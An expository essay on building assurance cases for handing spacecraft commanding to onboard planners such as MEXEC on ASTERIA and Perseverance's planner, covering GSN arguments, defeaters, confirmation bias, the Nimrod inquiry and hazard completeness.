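# Assurance cases for putting an autonomous planner in command of a spacecraft

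## From command sequences to onboard planners

An onboard planner is software that chooses and schedules a spacecraft's tasks. On most missions, people on the ground do this by writing a timed list of commands, checking it and sending it to the spacecraft. Engineers who want a planner to do this work instead have to show that the change is acceptable. They can do so with an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting.

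The rest of the spacecraft makes that argument harder to make, because the flight software that operates the vehicle and receives commands has usually passed tests designed for command lists written on the ground. ASTERIA, for example, a small space telescope built as a six-unit CubeSat, reached orbit in November 2017 and ran on command lists for almost two years. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) then put a planner called MEXEC in command for about two weeks. Deep Space 1, Earth Observing-1 and the Mars rover Perseverance have flown planners with more authority.

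### Writing and running a sequence

A sequence is a list of spacecraft commands, prepared on the ground, that run at set or relative times. *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) describes how a mission produces one. The team starts from a reference plan of activities and refines it until it meets the science objectives. Operators use planning tools to place those activities on a timeline alongside engineering work and check them against the flight rules, the written limits on how the spacecraft may be commanded. They then turn the plan into commands, check the flight rules again, verify that the finished sequence is correct, validate that it does what the mission needs, and send it to the spacecraft. Lead times vary widely. Cassini's team had a draft sequence two years before the main mission at Saturn began, and started the last round of revisions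 about 20 weeks before execution. Curiosity's operators plan the next one to three Martian days, or sols, from newly received data.

NASA rates planned sequences as typically less risky than commands sent in real time, because planned sequences are debated, tested and simulated at length first, while a controller in a hurry can pick the wrong file or build one with an error in it. Anyone arguing for an onboard planner has to contend with the safety record of planned sequences.

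A component called the sequencer runs the command sequence aboard the spacecraft. According to *MEXEC* (Troesch, Mirza and colleagues, 2020), ASTERIA's sequencer accepted two kinds of command. An absolute command starts no earlier than a given clock time, and a relative command starts no earlier than a given delay after the previous command. Either can start late if earlier commands run long. The sequence doesn't record why a command was included or what state the command requires. Some sequencing languages allow if-statements, loops and responses to events. The Spitzer telescope's operators could use one of these languages to insert extra observations from a prepared list, but nothing aboard the telescope predicted the consequences or made a new plan.

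### What fixed times cost

Until October 2023, Perseverance used the same command scheme as every earlier Mars rover mission. *In OBP We Trust*, by Parjan and Gaines, describes this scheme in detail. A master sequence covered one or more sols. It woke the rover and shut it down at fixed times, and it started sub-master sequences, which in turn started the sequences for particular activities such as a drive. Operators fixed the order of activities, their start times, the rover's naps and its heating before sending the plan to the rover. The master sequence could not express dependencies between activities.

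Operators can't predict exactly how long a drive will take or how cold the motors will be that morning, so they padded their estimates. Most of the padding went unused. Gaines, Chien and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover*, report that Curiosity's sub-masters finished more than 20% early on average; Parjan and Gaines, drawing on the same study, put the figure at 28%. Finishing early did little good because the rover stayed awake until the next activity's fixed start time. Staying awake uses a lot of energy, and Chien (2025) notes in *Trusted AI on Mars* that Perseverance drains its battery simply by being awake.

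If the padding is cut, an activity can run past its slot and cancel the next one, along with whatever depends on it. Operators then spend part of the following planning cycle working out where the plan broke. According to Gaines and colleagues, operators set durations long enough that this happens in fewer than one plan in a hundred. Teams therefore deliberately and routinely gave up a fifth or more of the time they had allotted to avoid a rare but disruptive failure.

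On ASTERIA, a bad forecast of momentum buildup could lead to safe mode, a minimal, stable state in which the spacecraft drops its tasks, even those that would have been safe to run, and waits for the ground. The satellite turned itself with reaction wheels, and outside torques slowly loaded those wheels with momentum. If too much built up, the satellite would lose control of where it pointed. ASTERIA's fault protection, the onboard software that detects dangerous states and responds to them whatever their cause, therefore monitored the momentum. If the momentum stayed above a threshold, fault protection put the satellite in safe mode and reset it. The satellite then lost its upcoming observations, and operators had to use the next ground passes (the periods in which a ground station can talk to the satellite) for recovery instead of downloading data. To avoid this, operators predicted the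 buildup with tools on the ground and scheduled cautiously.

### How MEXEC plans and executes

MEXEC (Multi-mission EXECutive) has three modules: a planner, an executive and a timeline library. The planner chooses and schedules tasks. The executive starts the scheduled tasks, checks their conditions in real time and reports the results. Together, the planner and executive make up the autonomy software. The timeline library does the planner's arithmetic. MEXEC relies on the flight software for a database of current spacecraft state and a dispatcher that delivers commands.

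Operators send up a task network instead of a sequence. Each task in the network has a priority and a command, which may itself start a whole sequence. Unlike a sequence, a task also includes constraints and impacts. The constraints are the states it requires before it starts, while it runs and when it ends, and the impacts are the changes it should cause at each of those points. For example, an observation might require a free camera before it starts and steady pointing throughout, and reduce the free storage. Operators can add a limit on how long the task can wait, a rule for skipping it, a command for the executive to send immediately if it fails, and a contingency for the planner, such as adding a replacement task from a stored template.

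The planner keeps a timeline for every state or resource that appears in a constraint or impact. An impact can set a value (camera on), change it by an amount (storage down by 200 megabytes) or change its rate. For example, suppose a battery holds 20 watt-hours at noon, and an observation would drain it at 6 watts for half an hour. The projected charge at 12:30 is 20 − 6 × 0.5 = 17 watt-hours. If a task already scheduled for 12:30 needs at least 18, the observation conflicts with it and cannot start at noon. The timeline library tries the observation at other times and returns the intervals in which it causes no conflict. New readings from the state database continually correct these projections.

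The planner works in a repeating cycle. It first commits tasks by passing to the executive every scheduled task due to start before the end of the commit window. Next it merges old impacts to save memory. Then it schedules new tasks, considering only those whose preferred start falls within a limited period ahead. It can also repair conflicts and shift tasks closer to their preferred times, but the ASTERIA team used neither of these optional steps.

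The length of the commit window follows from the cycle. The planner hands tasks over only at the start of a cycle. If cycles begin every 60 seconds, a task due in 50 seconds will come up before the next one, so the planner has to hand it over now. Each cycle must also finish before the next begins. Hence:

longest planning cycle < interval between cycles ≤ commit window

The planner does not change a task after committing it, because the command may already be running. The executive handles any conflict that arises after that point.

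The executive tests each task separately. It first waits for the start time and the other starting conditions, and the task fails if these do not hold within the time limit. Once they hold, the executive dispatches the command and monitors the conditions that must last throughout the task. The task fails if one of those conditions breaks, the command returns an error, or no reply arrives in time. It succeeds when the command has returned without error, the conditions have held, and the planned duration has passed. The executive reports each change of stage to the planner, which moves the task's effects on the timelines to match what happened.

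Troesch and colleagues combined these pieces on the ASTERIA testbed to address the momentum problem. They wrote a long-running monitor task that required momentum to stay under a limit set lower than fault protection's threshold. When momentum crossed the limit, the monitor task failed, the executive immediately started a sequence to dump momentum, and the planner removed observations from the schedule until momentum had dropped. Ground-pass tasks were exempt. Momentum crossed the limit four times, and each time the software recovered without tripping fault protection. However, all four crossings fell between tasks, so the run did not show the software interrupting an observation in progress. The team had planned to run the experiment in flight but lost contact with the satellite first.

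### When a task runs long

Suppose a satellite has two 20-minute observations to make, at 12:00 and 12:20. At 12:45 it must spend five minutes preparing its radio for a ground pass that lasts from 12:50 to 13:00. The first observation takes 30 minutes instead of 20.

A sequencer like ASTERIA's starts the second observation late, at 12:30, and the observation ends at 12:50. Radio preparation then starts five minutes late, and half the pass is lost. No fault has occurred, and every command has run in order and no earlier than its scheduled time. But the sequence contains no record that the pass matters more than the second observation, or that the pass has an end.

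With MEXEC running the same three jobs, the second observation requires a free camera and may wait up to five minutes for it, while the first has 35 minutes to report back. At 12:20 the camera is still busy, so the executive holds the second observation. The planner has already committed that observation and can no longer move it. At 12:25 the wait expires and the executive reports that the task has failed. The operators had attached a contingency, so in its next cycle the planner adds a new copy of the observation and looks for a free slot. There is no 20-minute gap before the pass, so it schedules the copy after 13:00. Radio preparation starts at 12:45, and the satellite gets its full ten minutes of contact with the ground.

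An operator could also have protected the pass in a sequence by leaving ten idle minutes before it, but those minutes would be wasted on every day when nothing overran. MEXEC does better here only because somebody wrote the right conditions. Without the requirement for a free camera, the executive would have started the second observation while the first was still running, which is worse than anything the sequencer did.

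Something close to that happened on the ASTERIA testbed. The satellite's commands had no documented durations, so the team inferred each one from the gap before the next command. The flight software also reported a sequence complete as soon as it had dispatched the command to run it, while the sequence was still in progress. When a sequence ran longer than its inferred duration, nothing prevented the next task from starting. Before the flight, the team fixed this by adding a constraint to the task network that kept any task from starting while a sequence was running. The missing durations and early completion reports had not kept ASTERIA from working under sequences, but they became dangerous when a new component relied on the inferred durations and the reports.

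On Perseverance, a component called the plan controller handles small timing changes without replanning. If the rover is idle and a later activity is eligible, the controller moves it earlier, and if an activity is not ready at its start time, the controller delays it. If the delay grows too long, the controller vetoes the activity and the planner looks for another slot. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which heating finishes early, so the drive starts and ends early, the science after it moves up, and the leftover time goes to extra observations or sleep.

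The wording of the plan also strongly affects which activities run. In one test that Parjan and Gaines describe, four activities formed a chain, and the second ran so long that the third no longer fit. The fourth was also dropped when it required the third to have "finished", but it ran when the requirement was "finished or not scheduled".

### Four spacecraft that have flown planners

| Spacecraft | Autonomy software | In command | Scope of authority |
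|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Space 1, a technology-testing probe | Remote Agent | Two runs, 17–21 May 1999, about 48 hours in all | Camera imaging for navigation, ion-engine thrusting, recovery from simulated failures |
| Earth Observing-1, an imaging satellite | Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment | From 2003–2004 until 2017 | Choice and timing of observations and downlinks, including follow-ups to its own findings |
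| ASTERIA, a CubeSat telescope | MEXEC | 4–20 September 2019 | Starting observations and pass setup in an order fixed on the ground |
| Perseverance, a Mars rover | Onboard Planner | Since 5 October 2023 | Timing of activities, choice of optional ones, waking, sleeping and heating |

Remote Agent combined a planner and an executive with Livingstone, a program that diagnosed faults by reasoning from a model of the spacecraft. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes the tight limits the project placed on the experiment. Two months before the flight, the project told the team that the software must not switch the camera off, because of concerns about thermal effects. It also cut engine thrusting from about four days to about 12 hours.

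Earth Observing-1 gave its planner, CASPER, much more freedom. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) describes an example in which the satellite photographs Mount Etna and onboard software finds fresh lava in the image. That finding becomes a new goal, so CASPER fits another observation into the plan, and an executive called SCL expands the plan into commands. The satellite first ran commands from CASPER in July 2003, while the planner was still on the ground. It took a calibration image on its own in October and began autonomous science observations early in 2004. The six-month demonstration became the mission's main way of operating and remained so until NASA switched the satellite off on 30 March 2017.

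The ASTERIA flight demanded far less of MEXEC than its design allows. It was meant to reproduce what sequences already did, and the team forced tasks into a strict order by requiring a counter to be exactly one higher for each task than for the one before. MEXEC had to fit in 2 megabytes of memory, which limited a task network to 100 tasks. ASTERIA's sequences could run to thousands of commands, so many tasks just started a sequence. Troesch and colleagues say that the flight did not seriously exercise the planning. The flight is good evidence that a planner can take over commanding on flight software designed without one, though it is only weak evidence of how well MEXEC chooses what to do.

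Perseverance's Onboard Planner is the only one of these planners still in use. It searches for start times that satisfy written constraints, using the same timeline library as MEXEC. In another talk, *Trusted AI on Mars*, Chien (2026) calls it a "search-based AI system" and reports that it had been in control for more than 700 sols by December 2025. It is unrelated to the two drives whose routes generative AI planned, the second on 10 December 2025, which NASA (2026) presents as demonstrations.

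### What authority moves

Castano and colleagues write that onboard autonomy "transfers aspects of command authority from the ground to the spacecraft". The aspects transferred vary by mission. In every case the spacecraft gains some control over timing, though only slightly on ASTERIA. Earth Observing-1 had the most control over the choice of tasks, as its software could add an observation that no person had requested. Perseverance's planner chooses only among activities that operators have supplied, some of them optional. An onboard planner can also respond to a failed task with a new plan within minutes, whereas a command sequence would have carried on regardless or left the problem for operators on the ground.

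Giving the planner control of waking, sleeping and heating is in some ways the most serious transfer, because these affect the rover's survival. A motor must be warm before it turns. The rover must be awake for most of its work, and asleep often enough to keep its battery charged. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) lists control of shutdown, wakeup and heating among the reasons this planner significantly increases the scope of autonomy. According to Moffi and colleagues, the master and sub-master scheme met its constraints through checks on the ground, whereas the rover now applies them on board from the plan file.

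Much of how a spacecraft is commanded stays the same with an onboard planner. Operators still write the activities, priorities and constraints. Perseverance's planner does not control communication windows, and it carries out activities only by starting sequences, as the old master sequence did. On Earth Observing-1, the executive's commands entered the flight software at the same level as sequences from the ground.

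With an onboard planner, operators lose the detailed forecast that a command sequence gives them. Castano and colleagues point out that operators can closely predict the state of a spacecraft running a sequence and compare the prediction with the data that comes down; a match means that all went well. With a planner, a small difference in temperature or battery charge can lead to very different activities that day, which may be just as correct. A planner can also schedule around a weakening component so smoothly that nobody notices the weakness. Perseverance revises its schedule 16 times a day on average, so its operators cannot review the exact schedule before the rover follows it.

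## What an assurance case is and how one can mislead

Operators who cannot review a planner's schedule in advance need grounds for trusting every schedule it might produce. In an assurance case, engineers put those grounds in writing so that others can examine and challenge them. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), from the British safety engineers' club SCSC, ties the argument to "a defined application in a defined environment". Putting a planner in command changes the application, so tests the spacecraft passed while following command sequences were for a different one.

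### Claims, evidence and the steps between them

A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is something a reader can inspect, such as a test report, an analysis or a flight record. An argument step is the inference from evidence, or from smaller claims, to a larger claim. Context specifies the conditions and definitions under which a claim holds. An assumption is a statement the author relies on without supporting it.

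Engineers often draw these parts in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. Wei, Foster and colleagues, in *ACCESS* (2024), call it the most widely used notation for assurance cases. In GSN a claim is a "goal" and a reference to evidence is a "solution". Here is a small argument about an imaginary satellite whose radio transmitter must not overheat:

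| Box | Shape | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 | Rectangle | The transmitter never exceeds its thermal limit in flight |
| Context C1 | Box with rounded ends | The limit is 60 °C; the panel under the radio reaches 35 °C at most |
| Assumption A1 | Oval marked "A" | No transmission lasts longer than ten minutes |
| Goal G2 | Rectangle | A ten-minute transmission that starts at 35 °C peaks at 52 °C |
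| Solution Sn1 | Circle | Report of the test in a vacuum chamber |

In the diagram, solid arrows run from G1 to G2 and from G2 to Sn1. Each stands for an argument step, in which the author asserts that whatever the arrow points to is enough to establish the claim it starts from. Hollow arrows tie C1 and A1 to G1, and both apply to everything below G1 as well. To explain a step, an author can put a parallelogram, called a strategy, between two goals. A hollow diamond marks a claim left undeveloped. The standard forbids loops, so no claim can end up supporting itself. Diagrams are optional, and Holloway, of NASA's Langley Research Center, has sketched five text-based notations for people who do better with words.

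SCSC states outright that drawing an argument does not guarantee that it is sound. Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues, in *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020), observe that GSN made arguments simpler to express but not better. GSN is useful because a critic can point to the exact box or arrow in dispute.

A1 is an obvious assumption to question when a planner is in command. While people write the sequences, they can keep every transmission under ten minutes. When a planner takes over, the text of A1 stays the same, but engineers now have to show that the task network or the flight software enforces the limit. The command durations that ASTERIA's team had to infer were a similar assumption that nobody had written down.

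### What the other safety documents leave out

Most assurance cases rely on other documents. For the radio, a hazard analysis would list overheating and its possible causes, such as a transmitter that fails to switch off. The test report would give the 52 °C peak and the conditions in the chamber. A compliance checklist would have a tick beside "thermal test completed". All three could be accurate and the radio could still overheat in orbit, because none of them contains the reasoning that connects a 52 °C peak in the chamber to the claim that the radio will never exceed 60 °C in flight.

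In *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*, Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani use STPA to find the hazardous actions and GSN to explain why the design eliminates or adequately mitigates the hazards. STPA is a hazard analysis that looks for unsafe commands and feedback between components.

Checklists have a particular weakness with new technology. In the 1970s, a British committee on workplace safety found that prescriptive rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect (Graydon and Holloway, 2016, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*). Britain therefore began to require operators to assess their own risks and justify their controls. Kelly (2003) describes a similar shift across Europe and calls the resulting argument and evidence a "safety case". A safety case is an assurance case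 whose main claim concerns safety.

On a spacecraft with no crew, the safety claim is usually that the spacecraft survives, and the mission claim is that it gets its work done. A radio that never transmits satisfies G1 but sends home no data. ASTERIA's safe mode protected the satellite, but the satellite missed observations as a result. Frequent entries into safe mode might therefore support the claim that fault protection works but count against the claim that the planner is useful.

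The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, however, counts the loss of a mission as an accident, alongside injury and pollution, in *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*. Under her definition, both claims are about safety. Either usage works if the author states which losses the claim covers.

### Three ways to defeat the argument

A defeater is a reason to doubt an argument. The German research institute fortiss publishes a machine-readable version of GSN online, in which a defeater can challenge any element, including a context or an assumption. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, sort defeaters by what they deny.

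A rebutting defeater contradicts the conclusion. If telemetry shows the radio at 63 °C during a ground pass, G1 is false, however careful the test was. The reading doesn't show which part of the argument failed, so engineers still have to look for it.

An undermining defeater is a reason to think the evidence is wrong. If the temperature sensor in the chamber read ten degrees low, the true peak was 62 °C and G2 is false. G1 might still be true, for instance if real transmissions last only four minutes, but the argument no longer gives a reason to believe it.

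An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence and denies that it supports the conclusion. In the test, the radio started at 35 °C and warmed by 17 degrees. Now suppose a planner schedules two ten-minute transmissions only two or three minutes apart, so that the radio is still 15 degrees warmer than the panel when the second one begins. If the radio sheds 40% of any excess heat in ten minutes, 9 of those 15 degrees remain at the end, and the new transmission adds its usual 17:

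35 + (0.6 × 15) + 17 = 61 °C

The radio has exceeded its limit even though the sensor was accurate, the test report contains no error and both transmissions obeyed A1. The author never considered two transmissions close together, perhaps because operators had never scheduled any. A new planner is especially likely to expose such gaps because it changes how the hardware is used without making the old test reports false.

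One repair would be to require the radio to be below 40 °C before each transmission. By the same arithmetic, it would then peak at about 55 °C. Operators could write this into the task network as a constraint, but the case would have to include evidence that the autonomy software satisfies it.

### Confirmation bias

Leveson objects to assurance cases altogether. She wrote in the 2014 mailing-list thread *NYTimes* that she took up the subject after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when she was advising the presidential commission and many people were proposing safety cases as the solution. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that people can always find an argument and evidence that something is safe, whether or not it is. Someone whose job is to prove a system safe will notice the evidence that helps and interpret the rest to fit. She concludes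 that an argument for safety should not be the basis for certifying anything.

This can happen to a conscientious engineer. In the radio example, someone who sets out to show that the radio stays cool might run the test at the hottest panel temperature, reasonably consider that cautious, and never ask what happens if the radio itself starts warm.

Defenders of safety cases largely concede the point about bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections because they rest on false premises, such as the idea that teams only write safety cases at the end of development, but they call the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs, in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), cites research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, and may be impossible, to produce.

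Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's safety-case rules for offshore oil, replied to Leveson's 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepts that the bias is real and says it is why British and Australian offshore regulators put so much weight on rigorous challenge. He also disputes her statement that offshore oil and other industries had much higher accident rates after adopting safety cases, and could find no source for it. In the 2014 thread, Peter Ladkin asked why, if the bias is such a big problem, the people who certify civil aircraft don't suffer badly from it too. This is a fair question about the alternatives, but it doesn't show that aircraft certifiers are free of bias.

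Wilkinson's remedy needs a strong, independent challenger. A team adding a planner to a CubeSat is unlikely to face anything like an offshore regulator, so the challenge has to come from colleagues or from how the team builds the case.

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein offer a method for the second, eliminative argumentation, which they set out in full in 2015. Engineers list possible reasons for doubt, called defeaters, for each claim, piece of evidence and inference. They then either give evidence against each defeater or leave it visible as an open doubt. Confidence grows as they eliminate defeaters. For the radio, a calibration record would eliminate "the sensor read low". A second test with two transmissions close together would confirm "the radio may start warm" rather than eliminate it.

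Version 3 of the GSN standard added notation for challenging an argument, and SCSC advises people to examine a case critically while they write, approve and maintain it.

I think these methods give an author a better task, because authors are more likely to find doubts when they look for them than when they look for support.

However, an engineer who never considers that two transmissions might come close together will not list that possibility as a doubt, so the method still depends on a good hazard analysis and on reviewers who did not write the case.

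### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The safety case that the manufacturer had produced for the aircraft in 2004–05 had missed the danger.

According to the summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The relevant fire hazard was among them. Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) adds that the people who flew and maintained the aircraft at its home base had no part in writing the safety case, and that very few of them knew it existed. Officials signed off the case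 during a PowerPoint session.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. They were long and obscure, they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and their writers argued that an aircraft was safe without examining why it might not be. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) presents Leveson's objections as echoing his. Haddon-Cave also warns that large GSN diagrams can give false comfort, and he repeats Kelly's description of a trap in which a writer claims that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refers the reader to the hazard log, where the mitigation is less clear-cut. Such a diagram can follow every rule of the notation, so a reader has to open the log to find the defeater.

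Leveson writes in her slides that the inquiry held safety cases primarily responsible for the accident. In his own account, Haddon-Cave spreads the blame across seven factors over three decades, including poor design from the 1960s onwards, fuel leaks that people had come to accept as normal, and cuts in funding. The outsourced safety case is sixth on his list. He considers it the best opportunity anyone had to catch the fatal risk of fuel near a hot pipe, though it did not create that risk.

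He still calls safety cases invaluable. He recommended making them short, writing them in-house with a major role for operators and maintainers, and renaming them "Risk Cases" as a reminder that their purpose is to manage risk. UK MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) records that the government accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations and rejected the new name. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, includes the Nimrod shortcomings in its guide for inspectors.

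Haddon-Cave agreed with two York engineers that it is counterproductive to reconstruct, years later, the safety case that designers should have written when a system was new. They preferred to start from present hazards and how people operate the system. A team adding a planner to old flight software could likewise spend months reassembling test records and learn little about what new commands the planner might issue.

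It is harder to establish whether safety cases prevent accidents. Leveson and Wilkinson agree that few rigorous studies exist, and Wilkinson points out that major accidents are too rare, and have too many other influences, for anyone to isolate the effect of safety cases. He cites a 2003 review of Britain's offshore rules by the Vectra Group, which found good support for the view that the rules improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. The evidence therefore mostly shows that safety cases can make people think harder, which the Nimrod case plainly did not do.

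### Putting numbers on confidence

A reviewer who finds no fatal defeater still has to judge whether the argument is strong enough, and some researchers propose calculating its strength. In most of their methods, an analyst scores each piece of evidence and a formula combines the scores into a level of confidence in the top claim. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve such methods and found that nine gave implausible results in some cases. Two others had no worked example that they could replicate, and the last method's example was not suited to their test.

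One of their cases has 21 hazards. With reasonable evidence for every hazard, the method gives the top claim a score of 0.801 out of 1. Graydon and Holloway then suppose that the evidence for one hazard turns out badly, and its score falls from 0.80 to 0.05. The top score falls only to 0.765, and the method still rates the argument acceptable. Because the hazards have equal weights, a drop of 0.75 in one of them lowers the top score by only 0.75 ÷ 21, or about 0.036. In ordinary safety practice, engineers would investigate such a bad result for a hazard before doing anything else.

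The same method's score also depends on how the hazards are grouped. When Graydon and Holloway relabelled 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, the score dropped from 0.765 to 0.079, although neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed. With another method, when they cut confidence that the hazard list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%.

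Proponents of scoring do have some evidence. Cyra and Górski, who developed one of the twelve methods, asked 31 master's students to rate arguments on a five-point scale. The method's ratings differed from the students' by 0.66 to 1.10 points, depending on the type of argument. When the students rated the same argument twice, their own answers differed by nearly as much, 0.62 to 1.03 points. Graydon and Holloway find this encouraging, but note that Cyra and Górski used the same experiment to tune the method and to test it. They are open to numerical scores if someone can show that different analysts reach similar scores and that higher scores go with fewer accidents. Work on scoring has continued since their review. In 2020, Ramakrishna and colleagues described a tool that generates safety cases and computes a confidence score for them.

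In eliminative argumentation, engineers count how many of the listed doubts they have eliminated. A count of five out of seven does not mean a probability of 5/7. The count avoids false precision and keeps open doubts visible, whereas an average would hide them. But it has the same bookkeeping problem, because an author can change the count by splitting one doubt into two.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby put logic ahead of numbers in Assurance 2.0, an approach they introduced in 2020 and developed further in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, from 2024. They first ask whether the argument is indefeasible, meaning that its authors have searched for defeaters so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision. Probabilities come second. To weigh a piece of evidence E for a claim C, they recommend measures that also consider how likely the evidence would be if the claim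 were false, such as:

log [ P(E given C) ÷ P(E given not-C) ]

Suppose the satellite's log shows a hundred transmissions, all hours apart and all below 60 °C. If the only remaining doubt concerns transmissions close together, the log would look the same whether or not G1 were true. The ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the hundred successes do not reduce that doubt. A long record without failures under sequences can be similarly uninformative about a planner that will use the spacecraft differently.

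Bloomfield and Rushby do not expect engineers to eliminate every doubt. The rest stay in the case as residual doubts, and whoever writes the case has to explain why the risk from each is small enough to tolerate. Someone with the authority to accept that risk then decides whether to fly, and NASA assigns that authority by rule.

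## The argument for adding a planner to a verified spacecraft

The engineers preparing MEXEC for ASTERIA had little time for new methods, so a small JPL research team used an assurance case to decide where looking for problems would be most useful. Smith, Feather and Huntsberger (2019), in *A Formal Model for Assurance Case Development and Efficient Testing*, drew the case as a short tree of claims. Smith, Feather and colleagues (2020), in *Software Assurance of Autonomous Spacecraft Control*, explain that ASTERIA suited them because the CubeSat was small enough for a quick trial and MEXEC's developers, who were still building and testing, could use the results. The project's formal reviews kept JPL's usual format.

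### The ASTERIA claim tree

In outline, the argument runs:

- MEXEC will operate correctly and safely.
  - MEXEC does not corrupt spacecraft software or data.
  - MEXEC's own execution is safe.
  - MEXEC's interactions with ASTERIA's operations and flight software are safe.
    - The team has identified all plausible interaction hazards.
    - The interactions are safe from every hazard the team has identified.

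The three middle claims each cover a different way MEXEC could do harm. It might overwrite memory that another program is using. It might malfunction internally, for example by starting a task whose conditions are not met. Or it might work as designed but send a command when the rest of the spacecraft cannot safely carry it out.

The tree supports "safely" better than "correctly". A planner that never scheduled anything would satisfy most of it, except the parts about hazards that arise when a needed command is missing. Evidence that MEXEC could do useful work came later, in flight, when Troesch and colleagues used it to observe the Moon, the asteroid Vesta, New York City and the star HD219134.

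### Why the effort went into interactions

The poster's figure has the labels "Standard software V&V", "Already well handled" and "Focus here". V&V, or verification and validation, means checking that software meets its specification and the need behind it. The first two labels fit the claims about corruption and execution, for which software engineers have established methods. "Focus here" fits the interactions, and the 2020 paper confirms that the effort went there.

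MEXEC's developers used the established methods. According to JPL's *Arcsecond Space Telescope Enabling Research in Astrophysics (Extended)*, engineers checked the software with static analyzers, programs that look for bugs in code without running it, and put it through a certification review before sending it to the satellite. Before storing an incoming task network, the planner also checks that its tasks and timelines fit in the available memory. These methods work well for errors wholly inside MEXEC. For example, an analyzer needs no information about ASTERIA's camera or reaction wheels to find an instruction that writes past the end of an array.

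Components can interact unsafely even when each one does its job. ASTERIA's team had to prevent a case of this when they gave fault protection a way to shut MEXEC down. Suppose fault protection orders a stop, and the planner stops first. The executive is still running, and its next task carries a command to load another task network, which restarts the planner. The stop order was right and the load command was valid, but MEXEC is back in control of a satellite that may be in danger. Troesch and colleagues also worried that a planner in the middle of a long calculation might take too long to respond to the order. They designed a separate manager component to handle such timing problems.

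Checking the planner alone would not reveal the restart, because the error depends on what the executive does a moment later. Finding it requires knowing how all the components behave when they run together. On most projects that knowledge is spread among several people, and on ASTERIA those people were busy. Smith and colleagues had six meetings with them, each about an hour long, to settle on interactions as the focus and then analyze the hazards. They say the assurance case led them to focus on interactions and to choose a hazard analysis designed for them.

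Their choice was reasonable, but it relied on the other two claims being as routine as they looked. MEXEC was new to flight, and some of its problems on ASTERIA didn't fit under any branch of the tree.

### Two premises of unequal difficulty

The claim that the interactions are safe rests on a completeness premise, that the team has identified all plausible interaction hazards, and a control premise, that the interactions are safe from each one. Let *P* be the set of plausible hazards and *I* the set the team has identified. Then:

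- Completeness: every hazard in *P* is also in *I*.
- Control: every hazard in *I* is under control.
- Conclusion: every hazard in *P* is under control.

The conclusion follows, so a critic who doubts it has to doubt one of the premises.

Engineers can support the control premise one hazard at a time. For the accidental restart, they can point to the design of the manager component and to tests in which the stop command arrives at awkward moments, which others can repeat. If the evidence for one hazard is weak, they know where more work is needed. Smith and colleagues generated parts of the assurance case automatically from their hazard table.

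The completeness premise is harder to support because it concerns hazards that nobody has written down. Engineers design safety tests around the hazards they have thought of, so passing those tests is evidence that the known hazards are controlled but little evidence that the list is complete. If a team controls 20 hazards perfectly and misses a 21st, every test of the 20 will pass, however many the team runs, and the conclusion will still be false.

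Evidence that the list of hazards is complete has to come mostly from how the team searched for them. Going through every command and report passing between components, and asking how each could go wrong, is more convincing than listing whatever comes to mind. But if the team's model of the system omits a connection, the search will miss the hazards there too. Smith and colleagues built their model from existing documents and had the developers confirm or correct it. Even this may miss behavior that nobody documented. Only runs on the testbed showed that ASTERIA's early completion reports could let a task start too soon.

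If testing or flight reveals an interaction hazard missing from the list, the premise that the list was complete is false, and the team has reason to ask what else the same search missed. Finding none is weaker evidence that the list is complete, especially when the planner has had few chances to do anything unusual.

No team can analyze everything that might happen, so people have to judge which hazards are plausible. On an established spacecraft, they base that judgment on experience of how it behaves, nearly all of which comes from running sequences. A pattern that no sequence has contained, such as the radio's two closely spaced transmissions, can therefore seem implausible.

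The completeness premise also holds only for a particular use of the planner. ASTERIA's hazard analysis identified further potential hazards, and ways to deal with them, that would matter only if the team used more of MEXEC's abilities than on the first flight. A hazard list that covers the first flight may therefore be incomplete for the next, even if the code does not change.

### Does the earlier verification still count?

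One could argue much more briefly that ASTERIA's flight software should handle MEXEC's commands as safely as it had handled commands from other sources. The software had passed its tests and then operated the satellite for almost two years, and MEXEC would send it the same kinds of commands as before.

The argument also requires the planner's commands to fall within the patterns that earlier tests and operations covered, including their order, their spacing and the state of the spacecraft when they arrive. The flight software must also still behave as it did during those tests.

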